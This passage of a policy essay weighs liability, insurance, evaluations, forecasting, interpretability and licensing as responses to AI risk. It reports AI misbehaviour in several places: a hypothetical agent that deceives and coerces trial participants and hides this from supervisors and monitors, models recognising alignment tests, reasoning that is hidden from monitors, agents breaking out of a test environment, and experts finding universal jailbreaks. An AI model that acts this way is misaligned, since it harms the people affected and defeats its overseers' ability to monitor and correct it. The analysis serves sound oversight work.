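| A tenth of the true risk | Releases without precautions: expected harm 10 | Releases without precautions: expected harm 10 |

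The better liability rule depends partly on which diagnosis is true. Strict liability is better if the developer is well informed, and negligence is better if it is moderately optimistic. The developer in the middle row thinks an accident would cost it 2.5 on average without precautions and 1 with them. Under strict liability, precautions would save it 1.5, which is less than they cost. Under negligence, the same precautions would free it from all liability and save it 2.5, which is more than they cost. Negligence uses the court's opinion of what is safe, while strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer.

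A court's judgment of a company's precautions is useful only if the court is well informed. Shavell notes that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out which precautions were worth taking and which ones the company took. Weil thinks this is a serious weakness of negligence for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable. A court could require established safety practices, but not a method that nobody has invented. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for such a method and to learn about its own risks.

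Weil's earlier post on LessWrong, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, adds that people suing for negligence under American law must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Not building the system doesn't count, even though in the example it is the only precaution that would have led to the right decision.

American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI similarly.

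Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answered that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage a project only if its risks exceeded its expected benefits. He thought that if a project benefits outsiders, the government should subsidise it directly rather than excuse the developer from paying for harm. That would work only if the subsidies went to the right projects.

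### Harms too large to pay for

No rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose the developer knows the true risk is 1% and faces strict liability, but is worth only 200. In a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, it would lose 200 and the victims would not be compensated for the rest. Its expected loss is 2 instead of 10, so it goes ahead for a gain of 5. A precaution that reduced the harm from 1,000 to 300 would be worthless to the company, because it would lose 200 either way. Weil makes the same point in the magazine Noema about a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

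In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would be left to sue the developer or hear the case, so liability adds nothing to whatever fear of death the developer already has.

This limit affects an advance charge less. A company worth 200 cannot pay damages of 1,000, but it can pay a charge of 9. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can never pay more in tax than it earns from sales. A tax on realised harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right decision about full release, because a tax that reaches the limit takes all the revenue and leaves the developer nothing to gain. But it fails for trials, because a developer that has already lost all its trial revenue in tax owes nothing extra for adding more people, so it runs too large a trial in the hope of later profits. The two-stage rule works in either case.

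### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to solve the problem of unpayable harms by making companies pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one was possible. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

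The court also decides that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation. While the company still exists and someone can sue it, it would pay for the catastrophe it risked.

This mainly corrects the company's incentives, but it also helps a little with ignorance. A company that thinks a catastrophe is impossible may still accept that its systems sometimes fail in smaller ways, and that a jury might take such a failure seriously. The jury's estimate of the danger then determines the size of the penalty, but the company's own estimate of the chance of a smaller failure still matters.

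The proposal depends heavily on how common near misses are. If a deployment like the one in the example has a one in ten chance of producing such a lawsuit, the company expects to pay only $200 million on average for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and fewer companies could pay that. Weil agrees that his approach would work badly if companies expected few warning shots, but he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare.

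A commenter on Weil's LessWrong post worried that companies would learn to prevent the small incidents without doing much about the large ones. That would be worse than doing nothing, because everyone else also learns about the danger from the small incidents. Weil replied that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. The condition is sensible, but a jury would have to judge a connection that AI researchers themselves do not understand well.

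Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If the jury in the example had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been a tenth as large. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. A regulator who approves systems before release lacks that evidence. Incentives would still suffer if the estimate were poor, so research into the size of the risk would make Weil's proposal work better. He has encouraged AI safety researchers to do it.

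The law is a further obstacle, because American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He also knows of no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that did not occur. Courts could change these rules, but he thinks legislatures are more likely to, and could do so before the first serious accident. An early law would matter because companies respond to the damages they expect.

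Even then, liability would miss part of what makes racing dangerous. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up. OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that causes harm. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm. A company can therefore add to the danger by speeding up its rivals without paying for it, however strict the rules on its own products are.

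### When liability works better than regulation

To choose between liability and regulation, Shavell (1984) considered whether injurers could pay, whether anyone would sue them, whether the regulator or the people who create a risk know more about it, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules.

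By these standards, liability seems suitable for a customer-service chatbot that gives someone bad financial advice. The developer probably understands its product better than a regulator does, can afford the damages, and has an identifiable customer who may sue. For a system that could help someone cause a pandemic, the limits on what the developer could pay and on victims' ability to sue favour regulation. But the developer may still know more than the regulator, which favours liability.

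Guerreiro and colleagues add that the developer's knowledge is a weaker argument for liability if the developer and the regulator disagree about what the evidence means. They think taxes on realised harm work well if developers are better informed than the regulator, the two sides don't disagree much, and courts can make developers pay. The United States relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs, an approach that suits those conditions. The European Union's bans on some uses of AI and its sandboxes for testing systems make more sense if developers might be seriously wrong about the risk.

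### Turning a risk estimate into a price

With insurance, someone other than the developer estimates the risk and stands to lose money if the estimate is wrong. Suppose strict liability covers the whole 1,000 units of harm and an insurer correctly estimates the risk at 1%. The insurer will charge a premium of at least 10, so the developer will give up a release that would gain it only 5. This holds even if the developer still believes the risk is 0.1%, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate.

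This works only if the developer has to buy the insurance. The developer thinks the cover is worth about 1, so a premium of 10 seems far too high. If insurance were voluntary, it would release the system uninsured. Voluntary insurance mostly attracts people who already take the risk seriously.

A premium can also reward precautions that the developer thinks are pointless. If precautions costing 2 reduce the risk to 0.4%, and the insurer can check that the developer has taken them, the premium falls from 10 to 4. A developer with a gain of 7 would then take the precautions, because it would make a profit of 1 with them and lose 3 without them.

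Weil wants legislatures to require insurance for advanced AI, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. He intends this partly for companies whose leaders underestimate the risk. A company could deploy its system only if it persuaded an insurer to offer an affordable policy or its investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. In effect, an insurer would approve systems before release instead of a regulator.

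The insurer counts only the harm it might have to pay for. If the policy in the example covered losses up to 200, the premium for a 1% risk would be about 2, and the release would go ahead. For this reason, Weil objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of American nuclear power companies and made them buy insurance up to the limit. He argues that a similar law for AI would leave the worst risks with the public. Insurers also wouldn't charge for the risk of extinction, because there would be nobody left to pay. Damages for near misses would make the premium reflect part of that risk, because the insurer might have to pay them.

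Insurers also need some basis for their estimates. A car insurer has millions of past claims, but nobody has claims data for an AI catastrophe, and a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each release had a 1% chance of disaster, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 releases in a row were safe. If each had a 0.1% chance, that figure would be 90%. An insurer that had seen 100 safe releases could therefore believe either estimate of the risk. At 0.1% it would charge about 1 and the release in the example would go ahead, while at 1% it would charge 10, which would prevent the release. Older releases may also be a poor guide to the risks of more capable systems.

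An insurer that cannot settle on a price may refuse to sell cover. Guerreiro and colleagues, citing a 2025 Financial Times article about insurers' fears of multibillion-dollar claims, report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. The researchers see this as a sign of how uncertain the risks are and how much people disagree about them. A developer can learn less from an exclusion than from a premium, because the insurer may think the risk is high or may have no idea how high it is. If governments made insurance compulsory while insurers were refusing to sell it, only companies rich enough to cover their own losses could release new systems, and they would again be relying on their own estimates of the risk.

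## Which problem do evaluations, forecasting and interpretability fix?

Insurers, juries and regulators need an estimate of the risk before they can price it. They can get one by testing an AI system, asking people to forecast what will happen, or studying the model's internal workings (interpretability). All three methods produce knowledge, so they seem to fix only ignorance.

The developer in the earlier example bore only a tenth of the harm and went ahead even after learning the true risk. But it could have lost sales if its customers had seen the same information and gone elsewhere. So the effect of a test depends on who learns the result and what they can do about it.

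### What a model can do

Capability evaluations measure whether a system can do a task when testers try hard to make it succeed. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The curve slopes down because agents fail more often at longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

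A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours would have an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. The average hides a lot of variation. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

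Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's older task set had too few long tasks to measure such models well. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

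Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same factor can be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

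A larger difficulty in estimating danger is that most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's update also included tasks that need judgement, such as designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models' attempts as borderline acceptable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tests may still be accurate about the tasks they contain, but someone who used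 them to predict how soon AI will run a laboratory could be badly wrong.

Naam's comparison also shows that a public test reduces outsiders' ignorance, since OpenAI and Google already knew how their models performed on real work. In that case the private information was reassuring, but it can also be alarming. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, so the public learned those. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

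### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

A test can also measure what people do with a model, which is closer to the harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

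A developer that feared its model would turn beginners into bioweapon makers had some reason to lower its estimate of that risk after this trial, and would have had good reason to raise it if AI help had tripled the completion rate. But only about nine people finished the core set of tasks, so the main comparison could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

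Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that AI help had a large effect on work done at a computer. It raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they often scored close to or above experts. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The exception was long-form virology questions, on which novices scored about the same with or without AI.

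The two results are compatible if handling cells and pipettes is the harder part for a beginner. A developer that read only the computer-based study would worry more than one that read only the laboratory study, and each could cite a careful experiment. Both developers would have to allow for the more capable models companies have released since.

### What a model tends to do

A model that can deceive its users may never do so. To find out what it tends to do, testers put it in situations where misbehaviour would be useful, such as a task it can finish only by cheating, and count how often it misbehaves.

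Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 such trials. A model that misbehaved 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.997^1000), so a rate of 0.3% is hard to rule out. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would lead to about 3,000 incidents. More trials could rule out lower rates, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is doubtful, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

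Testers also attack the safeguards around a model. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Among other things, it measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, although the experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of these results, adds that the report isn't meant to make policy recommendations. Ministers know more after reading the report, and a developer with weak safeguards may learn where they fail. But if nobody acts on the results, that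 developer earns the same as before and pays for the same share of any harm.

### How to score a forecast

Evaluations describe systems that exist. People have to forecast to judge a system that nobody has built, or a system's effects over many years. The organisers of a forecast usually start with a question that has a deadline and a clear way to settle it. Each forecaster gives a probability, reads the others' reasons, and may then revise it. The organisers often combine the answers by taking the median.

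When the deadline passes, they can give each person a Brier score, which is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 if they say 20%, about 0.18 if they say 5% to sound calm, and 0.25 if they say 50%. The rule gives people an incentive to report what they believe, which few executives have in interviews.

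Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for extinction. Nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and most of the forecasters will have died by 2100, a common deadline for such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem in 2022 when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-run questions. For distant events, the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what the other participants would say. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but this did little to close the gap.

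Waiting won't quickly settle the disagreement between the two groups either. Suppose both think the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years. If someone starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be right, ten years without extinction should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' forecast from 50% to about 50.1%.

Short-run questions give faster feedback. By 2025 the institute could score some of them, and the two groups had done about equally well. Both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had little relation to how much long-run risk they saw, so the experts' better forecast here is little reason to favour their higher estimates of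 extinction risk.

### A forecast that moved in three months

The AI Futures Project, whose takeoff scenario supplied the danger estimates in Gan's model, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggested that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

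In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

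Forecasters are right to revise their published numbers when they are surprised, but the size of this revision suggests that the August figures deserved little confidence, and the November figures may not deserve much more. The forecasters looked for the fault in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Their biggest piece of evidence was a report whose details Anthropic had largely redacted, and METR had warned that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

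Earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their scenario *AI 2027* with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours, but by March thought this much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it does not settle whether that forecast was too low.

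Developers use forecasts of performance to help them decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI has also acted on a forecast of harm. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

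The GPT-2 decision rested on the company's own informal judgement. It is much harder to find a developer that held back a system because outside forecasters had published a probability of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues want their November forecast to lead to an industry-wide pause, but the clearest influence in that episode was that evidence from inside a developer changed the forecasters' minds. The difference between the two uses fits the diagnosis of bad incentives, because a company gains from a good forecast of its next model's performance, while most of the benefit of a good forecast of catastrophe goes to other people.

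### Reading a model's internal workings

Testers who see only a model's answers cannot tell whether it behaved well because it was trustworthy or because it had recognised the test. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text.

In one simple method, researchers give the model two sets of texts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests, and average the activations (lists of numbers the model computes) for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary requests. The difference is (3, 0), so the first number distinguishes tests from ordinary requests. If a new text produces (3.5, 2), the model is processing it more like a test. Researchers can also reduce the first number while the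 model runs, which is called steering. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction affects what the model does and isn't just a coincidence.

Anthropic used this technique before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model had done very well in tests of misbehaviour, but it often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers steered it to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. Misbehaviour then increased in some tests, but it stayed comparable to or lower than that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic included the finding in the safety report it published with the model. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the work an influential example of what the field can do.

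The result removed a specific doubt about the good scores that further ordinary tests could not have removed. Its effect on the release is less clear. Because the result was mostly reassuring, it can't show whether the company would have stopped the release after a bad result.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on breaking models down into parts that people could understand. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating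 why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

Anthropic wants to monitor activations directly, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported a similar change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey also admits that alignment training, which is meant to make a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions, "often generalizes poorly", so developers may find a fault in a model and be unable to train it out.

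Monitors of this kind have to be extremely accurate, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of every million actions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm at 1% of harmless actions. It would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 would be real. Somebody has to pay for people or other AI systems to check them all. A developer that bears little of the harm may decide the checking isn't worth the money and set the monitor to raise fewer alarms.

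Interpretability mainly reduces the developer's ignorance, because its methods need access to the model's internals. Outsiders can study models that developers publish in full, but with other models they can study only what the developer lets them see. A regulator who receives a summary of such work still relies on the company that wrote it.

### What society does with the model

Even perfect knowledge of a model would leave out most of what Barnett meant by the "knowledge problem". Whether a model helps to cause an epidemic depends on what it can explain, whether anyone tries to start one, whether suppliers refuse to sell the materials, and how fast doctors notice. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that someone tries differ by a factor of ten, and so do their estimates of the chance that the defences fail. The overall risk is then uncertain by a factor of a hundred, no matter how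 precisely a laboratory has measured the model's contribution.

Trials such as the one with 153 novices measure a little of this because they include people, but the novices were volunteers following a researcher's schedule. Evaluations of a model alone and studies of its activations measure none of it. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 rested on a prediction about society more than about the model, and that prediction proved too pessimistic, at least over the nine months before the full release.

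Forecasters can ask about society directly, but they often set aside its response because it is so hard to predict. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which leaves out what may be the most important reaction to a forecast like theirs. If governments believed the forecast and stopped the companies, AI might not replace AI researchers in 2027, and nobody could say afterwards whether the forecast had been right.

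### When a bad result costs money

The developer in the earlier example would stop if somebody attached a large enough consequence to failing an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation shows the risk is 1%, and some customers' contracts let them cancel if a system fails the evaluation. The table shows what the developer does, depending on how much business it would lose and whether it accepts the result.

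| Business lost after a failed test | Gain left | Developer that still believes 0.1% | Developer that accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Counts 0.1: releases | Counts 1: releases |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | Counts 0.1: releases | Counts 1: holds back |
| 5 | 0 | Counts 0.1: holds back | Counts 1: holds back |

In the middle row, neither the information nor the contract would be enough alone. In the bottom row, the developer holds back even though it thinks the test is wrong. The evaluation now works as an incentive, and it depends on the customers' beliefs rather than the developer's. A law requiring a passing result would have the same effect, as would a public comparison that led enough buyers to choose a safer rival.

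A public comparison is a weak substitute for a rule, though, when the harm falls on outsiders. A bank might choose the model whose safeguards took experts longest to get past, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger start an epidemic.

Evaluation results can change a company's incentives even if no one has designed a policy to make them do so. Under negligence law, a record of a failed test can help a victim show that the company knew about the danger and took too little care. This gives the company a reason to act on the result, but also a reason not to run the test. Results can also affect sales and investment. Buyers and investors can take a long time horizon as a sign that a model is good at software work, so ranking models by time horizon gives the most capable ones free advertising. If greater capability also brings greater danger, publishing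 the ranking informs the public about the risk while increasing the reward for taking it.

Heavy consequences can also make a test less reliable, because they give the developer a reason to distort the result. If failing would lose the developer its customers, it gains by choosing an easy test, training the model to do well on that test, or trying several evaluators and publishing only the best result. If a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation, and the developer tries five evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A customer who saw only that pass would think the system was safe. To prevent this, the customer would need to choose the evaluator or see every result.

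## Which problem do licensing, audits and agreements to slow down fix?

A developer has much more reason to worry about an evaluation if it cannot sell the system without passing. Under licensing, an authority has to approve a system before a company may train or release it, so the developer has to produce evidence of safety before it can profit from the system.

In an earlier example, a release was worth 5 to a developer that bore 10% of any harm it caused. One system in ten had a hidden flaw, and a test costing 1 would have revealed it, but the developer skipped the test. Suppose the law now forbids any release without a clean result. The developer has a 90% chance of passing, so applying for a licence is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, and it runs the test. A developer that bore only 4% of the harm would not have run even a free test, but it now has the same expected gain from applying, so it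 runs the test too. A developer certain that its system is sound expects to gain 5 − 1 = 4, so it has even more reason to apply.

Licensing therefore addresses both bad incentives and ignorance. The developer can no longer profit from not knowing, and both it and the regulator learn something new from the test. This holds even if the developer doesn't care about the victims or doesn't believe in the danger. The two-stage approval rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend has the same advantage.

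But the regulator has to be able to judge the evidence. A flawed system causes 100 units of harm on average. If developers could get half of all flawed systems past the regulator, the expected harm from each application would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, compared with 10 without licensing.

### Licences and powers to block

The United States has no licensing law for AI, but its government already holds back some models. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework in which companies may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Five Democratic senators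 made a similar complaint in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published in August. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

Licensing loses much of its benefit when the criteria are secret. A developer that doesn't know which evidence will count can't set out to produce it, and may find it cheaper to lobby.

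Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for these models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Warner's Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the fine for refusing would be at least $100,000 a day. But King & Spalding point out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything the agency found. The bill would therefore reduce the government's ignorance, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

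*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft discussed by Senate negotiators that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. This differs from a licence mainly when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The model could then go on sale unless the government found a danger in time, whereas a licence would keep it off the market until the developer had shown that it was safe.

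### Who can judge the evidence?

ARI distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer has done what its own safety framework promised, from adequacy, which is whether the promise was good enough. It would let private verifiers help judge compliance but would always leave adequacy to the government. It thinks no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would have to judge both at first, in standing teams like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks.

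If a market did develop, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. In the last section, a developer that tried five evaluators had a 67% chance of getting a dangerous system past at least one of them. If it also had to satisfy an assigned evaluator with a 20% chance of missing the danger, its chance of getting the system approved would fall to about 13%.

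The Federation of American Scientists suggests using existing federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to assess AI developers. These centres take no money from the developers, but involving them would require time and resources.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a more demanding kind of approval in *How to pace the US frontier*. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk a company will create over a coming period, and the government would set a limit, such as 1% a month. The company could stay under the limit by slowing down, monitoring its models more closely, or using designs that are less efficient but easier to control. It would have a reason to take any precaution that convinced the assessors, whatever it believed about the risk.

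A 1% monthly limit on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. The AI Futures Project says even this limit might be extremely hard to meet during rapid progress. It also admits that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use the assessors' subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

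### Incumbents, delay and secret use

Critics of licensing worry that large companies will shape the rules and that small ones won't be able to afford to comply. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 proposal to give the Energy Department control over approvals. It cites Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

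One answer is to leave small companies out. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American companies were building the most advanced systems. A threshold like ARI's exempts a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, but it doesn't help a company trying to catch up with the leaders. If safety tests cost 1, a company that stands to gain 5 loses a fifth of its gain, while one that stands to gain 1 loses all of it.

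Delay is a more general problem. If outsiders would gain 20 a year from the system in the example, they would lose 10 during a six-month review, as much as the expected harm the review prevents. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules may push development into countries with less oversight, and that a precautionary approach offers little guidance about what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Licensing works best when the regulator can name a danger and a test for it. It can't force developers to produce evidence about a danger nobody has thought of.

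Licences that apply only to releases also do not cover what happens inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule about products on sale would not have stopped them. ARI would cover internal use and would let senior officials order a halt to dangerous development in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

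### What the disclosure and audit laws require

American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices but don't make them wait for approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to warn an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

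New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million, requires them to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

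A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold, so it adds little to the developer's expected costs. The European Union's AI Act sets larger penalties for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must normally notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order them to withdraw a model and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

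The Act comes closer to licensing in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, although they usually do the checks themselves. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

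The disclosure rules mainly reduce information asymmetry. A company learns nothing new by publishing its test results, but customers can respond by cancelling contracts, investors can ask questions, and victims can use the results as evidence in court. A disclosure law can therefore make a failed test cost the developer business, as in the last section's example. If the developer believes its system is safe and has no evidence to the contrary, it has nothing alarming to disclose.

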